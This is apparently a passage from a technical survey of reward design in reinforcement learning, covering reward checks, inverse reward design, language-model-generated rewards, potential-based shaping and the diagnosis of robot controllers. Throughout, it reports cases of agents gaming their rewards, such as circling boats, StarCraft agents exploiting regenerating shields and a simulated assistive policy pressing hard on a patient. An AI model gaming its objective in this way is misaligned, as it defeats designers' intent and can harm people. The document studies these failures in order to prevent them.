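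The simplest check is to find two trajectories that people would agree on how to rank and compute the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. The crash earned the higher return in seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns.

A more demanding check adds a successful trip and measures how much risk the reward tolerates. Let $p$ be the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Then

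$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

and rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at which driving breaks even:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

Suppose a successful trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −1,000. Driving then scores higher than staying parked as long as the car completes more than ten trips per crash. To require 100,000 trips per crash, the designer would have to set the crash at −10 million. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have scored a policy above staying parked if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for those drivers. One of the nine, though, was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. For a legged robot,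 the corresponding trajectories might be reaching the goal, standing still and falling halfway.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty can teach an untrained policy never to move, but argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

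Two further checks test for definite faults. The first is for shaping, which rewards helpful steps rather than the outcome itself. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but most designers don't use them. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly shaped the reward. Eight of these were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight kept the shaping separate from the true reward. The second check tests for loopholes by taking an observed bad trajectory, removing the bad behaviour on paper and comparing the two returns.

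The four warnings are missing attributes, redundant attributes that count the same outcome twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and an incomplete published description of the problem. Only one of the ten publications gave the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step in full.

The checks differ in how much the designer has to imagine in advance. A designer could have found Bora's twisted waist by going through the list of joints and looking for one that the reward ignored. Comparing blocking the ramp with merging slowly also exposes the flaw in the highway proxy, but a designer would have little reason to think of blocking the ramp before a trained policy did it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison into a metric for how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's preferences, but cautions that the result is only as good as those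 preferences.

### How experts tune rewards

Knox and colleagues flagged trial and error more consistently than any other practice. All eight teams that described their reward design to them had trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way.

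The study used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

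Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true measure, then changed the learner's discount factor or learning rate and ranked them again. The rank correlation between the two lists was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward kept the agent fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. Across four learning algorithms and a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward's success with one learner is therefore poor evidence that the reward itself is good.

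They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone, yet 97 percent shaped the reward. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard algorithm.

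The main cause of the invalid rewards was a misunderstanding of return. Most participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a matching number, and only 30 percent mentioned how reward adds up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. This reward works when food and water are three steps apart. When they are nine steps apart, the agent has only a 39 percent chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty, so it does better by staying at the water and collecting 0.5 on most steps. The participant had judged each condition correctly but had not considered how often a policy could visit it, which the occupancy measure records.

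Booth and colleagues studied only one toy task, and an engineer would spend more than an hour on a robot's reward. But that reward would have many more than four numbers, and the engineer would have no true measure to check them against.

### The written reward as evidence

If competent people write rewards that work only in the situations they had in mind, a learner could take those situations into account when interpreting the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one.

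Let the reward of a trajectory be $w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as steps on grass and $w$ gives their weights. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the expected feature counts when a robot optimises $\tilde w$ there. If the true weights are $w^*$, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

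where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The probability that some candidate $w$ is the true reward is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before anyone has seen the written reward. The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without it, the method would favour any $w$ under which all behaviour scores well.

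In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think to penalise it. If the robot later works on a map with lava and takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight through. The lava count is zero for every policy on the training map, so in inverse reward design the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor $\tilde Z(w)$. Large penalties for lava therefore remain as plausible as they were under the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw several candidate rewards from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. Since some candidates penalise lava heavily, the robot goes around it.

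In experiments, the method entered lava less often than a literal optimiser, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It worked less well when the designer had written the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold.

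Inverse reward design protects against faults in the reward that appear in new situations, but not against those that appear during training, because it assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the training environment. Bora's robot drifted and Pan and colleagues' cars blocked the ramp in the environments for which the rewards were written, so the method would have treated that behaviour as what the designer wanted. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which for a robot could mean a full training run each time.

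Later work in this line gets more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into a distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments that expose a bad reward. In one case, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road that a simple heuristic had rated as easy. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces many misspecified rewards to the designer's mistaken beliefs about the agent, and chooses questions for the designer on that basis.

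### Rewards written by language models

Since Ma and colleagues introduced the Eureka method in 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 reward-design methods in a common framework and describes the loop that most of them share. A language model receives a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains and scores a policy for each candidate, and the language model then revises the reward whose policy scored highest.

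In one iteration of Eureka on a simulated button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight rewards, and the system trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst never did. The system kept the winning reward and gave the model data on how that reward's components, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version. Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, which may explain why extra rounds bring less and less improvement.

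The search replaces one specification problem with another. In the notation of the field, it looks for

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm produces from reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the score that selects the winner. The language model can write whatever reward it likes as long as the resulting policy scores well on $F$. Because $\mathcal{A}_M$ is part of the formula, the winning reward may also suit only that learner, as Booth and colleagues found for rewards written by people.

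The methods differ mainly in their choice of $F$. Eureka uses the benchmark's score, such as the success rate. RDA (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge images of the finished behaviour, without access to the benchmark score. REvolve (2025) was designed around human preferences. CARD (2025) screens rewards before training by testing whether they rank successful trajectories above failed ones, in effect automating Knox and colleagues' comparison.

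Under equal training budgets, six published methods performed similarly, with REvolve strongest on most benchmarks. The researchers tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. They combined simple choices into two new methods that differ only in how they select the winner. The one that used the benchmark's own reward ranked first overall, and the one that used a visual judge ranked second. This ranking is based on benchmark scores, so it can't show whether those scores measure what people want.

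In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched the trained policies and judged all nine unnatural, and the walkers and crawlers flailed. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable scores. The problem is therefore in the benchmark's reward, not the learning algorithm. A search that selects policies by this reward can choose one that doesn't walk, even if the language model writes its own reward terms carefully.

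Visual judges don't use the benchmark's formula, but they can score only what the video shows. Human raters' judgements of whether a task had succeeded correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but at only 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where success depends partly on speeds that are hard to estimate from video. These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both from the research team. At one point the vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant outcome, and people noticed only when they checked the clips. The researchers recommend giving visual judges direct readings of quantities such as speed.

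The most serious case came from Assistax, a benchmark for robots that assist patients. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences.

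## Shaping the reward without changing the best policy

Designers add shaping rewards for intermediate steps to help a learner that would otherwise succeed only by chance. These rewards can easily make those steps worth more than the result, but one form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. One neural network kept the balance while another steered. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024).

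In their first experiments, they rewarded the controller for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

A bicycle riding in a circle spends half of each lap approaching the goal and half moving away. We can simplify this to a loop of four steps, two toward the goal that earn 1 each and two away that earn 0. Each lap then earns 2, and at a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a discounted return of about 50. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a bicycle close to the goal does better by circling than by arriving, unless the reward for arriving is roughly 50 or more.

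The simplified reward doesn't fully explain why the bicycle circled at the start. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 on every step, not every other step as circling does, so it is worth more than circling at the start if the goal is more than about 70 steps away. The reward gave circling a positive return, but the learner may also have failed to find a better policy.

### Potential-based shaping

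The bicycle's reward lacked a charge for losing ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to set that charge so that the best policies stay the same. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

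$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this adds to the return, we sum it over an endless episode with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After $T$ steps, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left, and the first part shrinks to zero because $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded. The total depends on where the episode starts and on nothing that the policy does afterwards. For every policy $\pi$, therefore,

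$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

where $J'$ is the expected return with shaping and $J$ the return without it. Because this holds for every policy and not only the best one, shaping preserves the whole order of returns, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change to it can alter the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses another form needs further assumptions about the environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to extra rewards that did not have the potential-based form.

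Suppose the earlier loop starts 10 steps from the goal and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the two steps toward the goal earn 1 each and the two steps away earn −1 each, so a lap earns nothing. The table gives the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99.

| Step | Distance to the goal | Reward for approaching only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 1 | 1.09 |
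| 2 | 9 to 8 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 0 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 9 to 10 | 0 | −0.90 |

The last column adds up to 0.36, but circling gains no advantage, because every other behaviour gets the same discounted total of shaping rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward, since single steps around it may earn a positive amount. Over endless laps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 10. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal also gets 10, and so does one that stands still and collects 0.1 per step. Because these totals are equal, any positive reward for arriving makes arriving better than circling.

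The guarantee holds for any bounded potential, but some help the learner more than others. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the highest return obtainable from each state. The best obtainable return with shaping would then be zero everywhere, so a poor action would immediately produce a loss. A designer who knew that function wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the chosen direction about 80 percent of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

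### Where practice breaks the guarantee

Training episodes don't last forever. They stop at a time limit or when the robot falls, and then the leftover term doesn't vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the return of an episode $\tau$ that ends after $H$ steps as

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy influences the final state $s_H$, so it can increase its return by ending the episode in a state of high potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) identifies this dependence on the agent's actions as the reason the guarantee fails.

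Suppose a walker earns 2 for being upright at the end of a short episode, and the potential is the distance covered in metres. Ignoring discounting, a careful walker that covers 3 metres earns 2 + 3 = 5, while one that throws itself forward, covers 6 metres and falls earns 6. The shaping has created a new hack, even though the shaping reward followed the formula at every step.

In 2017, Grześ proposed fixing this by treating the potential as zero in the state where an episode ends. The careful walker then loses its 3 on the last step and the falling walker loses its 6, which leaves returns of 2 and 0. However, if the base reward is sparse and given only for reaching the goal, every episode that misses the goal ends with the same return, no matter how close it came. For this reason, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves the final potentials in place,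 which speeds up learning but may change the best policy.

The guarantee is also sensitive to what the potential depends on. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews extensions of the guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change over time without affecting the best policy. Other researchers proposed a way to convert any extra reward into potential-based form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Their own method reduces the shaping to zero by the end of training.

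If a designer leaves the discount factor out of the formula and rewards plain progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, while the learner discounts future rewards, the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly.

### The same hacks as before

When the conditions hold, potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return. If the base proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, the shaped proxy does too, by the same margin. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the two proxies are equivalent, so the shaping neither introduces new hacks nor removes any that the base reward already had.

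Adding a potential for progress around the course to the score in OpenAI's boat-racing game would not have reduced the lead that a boat circling in the lagoon had over a boat that finished. To make finishing the better choice, the researchers would have had to change the base reward. Bora's penalty on the humanoid's drift worked because it was not potential-based. A drifting robot accumulated a larger total penalty than a standing one, and a potential-based term cannot create that difference.

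Shaping can, however, change what the learner finds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) studies learners that store a Q-value, an estimate of the return that follows, for each state and action in a table. A learner that starts with these estimates raised by the potential makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts without the increase and receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore works like an initial guess that experience can overwrite. A good guess can fix a search failure but not a specification error, and it may even lead the learner to an exploit that it would otherwise have missed. Because Wiewiora's result is for tables, it is only a guide to what happens in a neural network.

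Potential-based shaping may speed up training only slightly on a robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based and ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid and found that the potential-based terms made training converge only marginally faster but were much less sensitive to their scale. The theory predicts this lower sensitivity, since doubling a potential doesn't change the best policy, whereas doubling an ordinary term may change it.

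### Energy as a potential

A designer still has to find a potential, and for a machine, mechanics offers one. Physics can also enter training as a loss on the policy, but Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, put it into the reward. Their method, H-EARS, uses

$$R_{\text{H-EARS}} = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \lambda\,a^\top Q a$$

$$\Phi(s) = \alpha_{\text{task}}\Phi_{\text{task}}(s) - \alpha_{\text{energy}}E(s)$$

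The task potential $\Phi_{\text{task}}$ might be closeness to the goal. $E$ is the machine's mechanical energy, kinetic plus potential, and the engineer needs to model only the largest contributions to it, such as those from the motion and height of the torso and limbs. The two $\alpha$ weights set the strength of each potential. The last term penalizes large commands, with $Q$ setting how heavily each actuator's use counts and $\lambda$ setting the overall strength of the penalty.

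The effort penalty removes this guarantee by design. When $\lambda$ is above zero, the best policy earns somewhat less task reward but uses less effort. The potentials then leave the best policy for this new objective unchanged, provided the conditions on episode endings hold. The published H-EARS algorithm applies the formula on every step and does not set the potential to zero at the end, so it is uncertain whether the best policy stays unchanged in tasks where a fall ends the episode.

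Liao and colleagues justify the penalty on commands with the example of a controller that jerks a joint back and forth at full torque. The energy it adds on one step roughly cancels the energy it removes on the next, so the energy potential barely penalizes the jerking, while the penalty on commands applies at every step. More generally, because the shaping terms form a telescoping sum, no potential can penalize one behaviour more than another overall, so a designer who wants smooth commands has to change the objective.

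The energy potential does not change the exact policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Shaped and unshaped returns differ by a constant, whose gradient is zero. This weakens Liao and colleagues' argument that the potential adds an informative term to the gradient. Any benefit must come from how a learner estimates returns from limited data.

They also derive a bound on what an inaccurate energy model costs, as a fraction of the return:

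$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma\,\alpha_{\text{energy}}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\epsilon)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the relative error of the energy model. For an error of 20 percent, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha_{\text{energy}} = 0.01$, the paper states a loss below 5 percent, but those numbers give about 50 percent. A learner that finds the best policy doesn't need the bound, because a wrong potential doesn't change which policy is best. A bad energy model can still slow learning or mislead an imperfect learner.

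The experiments are more encouraging. Liao and colleagues added H-EARS to four standard learning algorithms and trained each with five random seeds on four simulated tasks. The mean return was higher with H-EARS in 12 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task. The table shows the results for two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

| Task | SAC alone | SAC with H-EARS | DDPG alone | DDPG with H-EARS |
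|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 3,157 | 4,183 | 610 | 456 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,520 | 3,354 | 1,490 | 1,580 |
| Lunar lander | 268 | 289 | 231 | 250 |
| Humanoid | 4,988 | 5,228 | 1,524 | 1,620 |

Several of the smaller differences, including both for the humanoid, are well within the variation between seeds. The comparison also favours H-EARS somewhat, because the experimenters tuned its three weights for the tasks but left the original algorithms at their default settings.

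Only part of the improvement comes from shaping. The penalty on commands, which changes the objective, mattered more than the energy potential. SAC with only the penalty reached 84 percent of the full method's return on Ant and 86 percent on Hopper, while plain SAC reached about 75 percent on both. Removing only the energy potential from the full method lowered the return by 9 percent on Ant and 7 percent on Hopper, while removing only the penalty lowered it by 17 and 21 percent.

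Liao and colleagues also claim that the task and energy potentials must stay separate, because a version that merged them did a third worse on Ant. But the weighted sum of two potentials is already a single potential, so the separation can't explain the gap. Their settings table also lists the merged version without the penalty on commands, although they say in the text that the penalty was the same.

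The Ant policy trained with DDPG performed worse and varied far more between runs. Liao and colleagues describe a tendency towards passive, low-energy postures such as crouching, and add that DDPG explores through large random commands, which the penalty discourages. Setting $\lambda$ to zero restored the original performance, so the penalty was at least necessary for the failure. Like the effort terms in the previous section, it creates a risk that the robot saves effort by hardly moving.

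### Velocity terms

Robot rewards often contain another term that designers rarely question, a penalty on velocity. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested whether it is necessary for stabilisation, which means bringing a system to a target and holding it there. They wrote the reward as

$$r_\beta = r_0(q) - \beta\,e_v(v)$$

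where $r_0$ depends only on the configuration $q$, such as joint angles and position, $e_v$ grows with the square of the velocity $v$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They trained policies with PPO on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to bringing a humanoid to a standstill at a target, with five seeds for each weight. The policy always observed the velocities, and success always required a low speed, even when the reward ignored speed.

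With no velocity penalty, between 87 and 100 percent of trials succeeded, depending on the task, and the average longest stay at the target ranged from 6.7 to 14.9 seconds. Large penalties made performance much worse. At the highest weight, two of the swinging systems never succeeded, and the humanoid's longest stay fell from 6.7 seconds to less than 0.1 seconds.

A controller can still learn to brake when its reward depends on position alone. The pendulum gets the same reward on reaching upright whether it arrives fast or slowly, but if it arrives fast, it swings past and gets less reward afterwards. The learner estimates future return from both position and velocity, so it credits actions that slow the pendulum in time with the better positions that follow.

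Classical trajectory optimisation, which computes a single motion from a known model, benefited more from velocity terms. One test used the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the base. Without a velocity penalty, the solver found motions that spent almost no time at the target. With a penalty weight of about 2, the motions averaged 3.8 seconds there. Zhang and colleagues explain that without the penalty, many candidate solutions can be about equally good, so the solver has difficulty choosing a direction in which to improve. Designers who use the same term in reinforcement learning may be correcting for a problem that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

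It is less clear why large penalties do so much damage. Zhang and colleagues blame rare moments of high speed, which produce extreme returns and disrupt the learner's estimates. When they capped the squared velocity in the penalty at 4, performance largely recovered at a weight of 1. In one Pendubot run, the time at the target rose from 0.02 to 5.7 seconds. But the cap also reduces the penalty for a fast upward swing. Without it, hanging still may have earned a higher return than swinging up, which would be a specification error rather than a training problem. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

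The policy still needs to observe velocity. When Zhang and colleagues removed velocity from the observations but kept the same reward, the Pendubot's time at the target fell from 7 seconds to almost nothing. They also prove that, without friction or other damping, no smooth policy that reacts only to the current position can make a system settle at the target. The losses were smaller for a robot arm and the humanoid, where a lower-level joint controller and contact with the ground supplied some damping.

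The result covers simulated stabilisation and reaching tasks and depends on a reward that specifies the whole target configuration. Zhang and colleagues showed this with the arm, which has seven joints, one more than it needs to hold its hand at a given position and angle. When the reward specified only the hand, the policy held the hand in place while the joints kept drifting. As with the waist of Bora's humanoid, this movement affected nothing that the reward measured. Joint speed was low enough on 9 percent of time steps, compared with 76 percent when the reward specified every joint angle. Adding a velocity penalty with a weight of 0.001 to the hand-only reward raised the share from 9 to 78 percent, though larger weights eventually spoiled this reward too.

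## Testing the controller and finding the cause of a failure

Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of their robot arm's joints, which the reward for the hand's position ignored, and so noticed that the joints were drifting. The return alone would not have revealed the drift. To judge a trained controller, an engineer therefore needs measurements that don't come from the reward, such as distance covered, falls, contact forces and which foot is off the ground.

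*Assisted Robust Reward Design* describes a study in which 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for a simulated car. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They used these tests only for evaluation, although they could have built them into the reward.

The engineer should record the return as well. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only three reported it. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether frequent collisions came from a weak optimiser or from a reward that penalised them too little.

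The next step is to run the policy without exploration noise. A PPO policy for a robot usually outputs an average command and adds random variation, which helps it discover better actions during training. In a test, the robot should receive only the average command. The engineer should then watch some random episodes and some of the worst-scoring ones, and plot every joint angle. If a joint stays at its limit, as the waist of Bora's humanoid did, probably nothing in the reward discourages the movement.

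### Scoring the intended behaviour

Suppose the robot does something unwanted. To choose a remedy, the engineer runs the intended behaviour, or the nearest available demonstration of it, and computes its return under the proxy reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\text{intended}) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\text{learned}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{specification error}$$

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\text{intended}) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\text{learned}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{search failure}$$

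The remedy for a specification error is to change the reward or make the unwanted behaviour impossible. For a search failure, the remedy is to help the controller learn, for example with a better starting policy, easier early tasks or potential-based shaping.

In an invented example, a wheel-like robot should roll forward, and its reward at each step is its forward speed in metres per second plus the absolute value of its spin in radians per second. At the fastest roll its motors allow, it moves at 0.5 metres per second and spins at 4 radians per second, which earns 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 per step. The trained robot instead rocks in place. Its forward velocity averages 0 and its absolute spin averages 6, so it earns an average of 0 + 6 = 6 per step. The reward is wrong because it favours rocking over rolling, and more training would only make the robot better at rocking.

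The engineer replaces absolute spin with signed spin, which counts backward rotation as negative. Rolling still earns 4.5, while rocking averages 0. If a robot trained on the new reward still rocks, the learner has failed to find the better behavior, and rewriting the reward again would not address the cause.

The result depends on how good the demonstration is. In this example, forward speed is 0.125 times spin, so rolling earns 1.125 times the spin. If the robot that rolled at 4 radians per second in the demonstration could have reached 6, its best roll would have earned 6.75 under the original reward. That is more than rocking earns, so the fault would have been a search failure. Even a poor demonstration is strong evidence of a search failure if it outscores the learned policy. A lower score is weak evidence until the engineer has estimated what the best version of the demonstrated behavior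 would earn.

Both behaviours need the same starting states, episode length, termination rules and discount factor. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they compare trajectories, because they are judging the reward as a description of the task. An engineer diagnosing a learner should use the training discount factor, because the learner maximised the discounted return. Repeating the comparison with exploration noise is also useful, because a delicate gait may score best without noise but cause constant falls with it, and a learner such as PPO optimises the return with noise included.

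When no demonstration exists, the engineer can make one. A hand-written controller may be enough, even if it works for only a few seconds. Another option is to train with extra help and score the result under the original reward. Sripada and Warrier could have done this with the roll they obtained by locking their robot's hips. If neither option works, the engineer can use Knox and colleagues' loophole check and score a version of the bad trajectory corrected on paper. This check has a weakness as a test for search failure, because the robot may be unable to perform the corrected trajectory.

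The test also covers only the behaviours that someone thought to score. On a slippery floor, the wheel-like robot might spin on the spot at 5 radians per second and earn 5 under the corrected reward, which is again more than it would earn by rolling. The reward therefore needs to be tested again after every repair. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damaging enemies and let the enemies' shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

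### A curriculum gate that never refused

Tests can mislead for reasons unrelated to the reward, and Bora documents several such cases on the same simulated humanoid. One involves a *curriculum*, which starts training on easy versions of a task and makes the task harder as the policy improves. A gate, usually a threshold on some statistic, determines when the difficulty increases.

Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg by following a reference motion. The gate increased the size of the motion whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. For a set of $n$ joints, a motion of $T$ steps and an error $e_j(t)$ in joint $j$ at step $t$, that average is

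$$\bar e = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{j,t}|e_j(t)|$$

Suppose no error exceeds $\epsilon$, except that for a share $\rho$ of the motion a single joint is off target by as much as $e^*$. The large misses add at most $\rho T e^*$ to the sum, and all the other errors add at most $nT\epsilon$. Dividing by $nT$ gives

$$\bar e \le \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon$$

A gate with threshold $\tau$ therefore accepts every such failure with

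$$e^* < \frac{n(\tau - \epsilon)}{\rho}$$

The limit is about 6.7 radians for ten joints, a threshold of 0.25, a miss lasting 30 percent of the motion and other errors of up to 0.05. That is more than a full turn, so the gate could not have rejected any miss the hip could physically make.

In training, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians). A miss of that size over 30 percent of the motion adds only about 0.03 to the average error, and the logged error was 0.06 to 0.07. The robot kept both feet on the floor throughout. A rule against falling did not help, because a robot standing on both feet seldom falls.

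The gate's record contained a warning, because the gate had never blocked a rise in level. It raised the level seven times, at intervals of 41 to 44 training iterations, and the rate limit allowed one rise about every 42. A gate that opens at every check gives no information about whether the policy has the skill, so Bora recommends logging each time the gate blocks a rise and distrusting any curriculum in which it never does.

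The main fix is to use the largest error instead of the average, and to count only the joints that the motion moves. The 59-degree miss would then have been four times the threshold. Bora adds a condition on the outcome, which requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and to reach a minimum height.

A stricter gate can instead be impossible to pass. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50 percent of the swing, although the reference motion achieved only about 30 percent when played at half size. Playing the reference without feedback at every level of the curriculum shows whether a threshold is achievable, because if the reference meets it, some policy can too.

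Saved policies caused another problem because the files stored the network but not the curriculum level. A speed curriculum that had reached 1.7 metres per second restarted at 1.0 in the next stage and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations. Scores from the two stages came from tasks of different difficulty. Bora's remedy is to save the level with the network and to compare policies only on a fixed set of test conditions.

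### Errors from noise and timing

During training, the foot the robot was supposed to lift measured 61 to 69 percent of its target height. Without exploration noise, the policy did not lift the foot at all. The noise moved the target angle by about 6 degrees at the hips but about 40 degrees at the ankle, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, a little over half the robot's weight.

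Averaging more episodes would not have corrected this score, because the average would still converge to the height produced by the noise. Bora fixed the measure by testing the policy without noise and counting height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton. The force limit matters even without noise, because a policy could learn to tip its foot.

A push test went wrong because of timing. Bora started many simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 percent of the robots, but one of 2.0 metres per second knocked over only 50 percent.

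Walking repeats with some period $P$, and a robot's chance of falling depends on where in the step the push arrives. Robots that start together are all at nearly the same point, $\phi_0$. If $p(m \mid \phi)$ is the chance that a push of size $m$ at point $\phi$ causes a fall, the test measures $p(m \mid \phi_0)$, while the engineer wants the average over the whole step:

$$\bar p(m) = \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(m \mid \phi)\,d\phi$$

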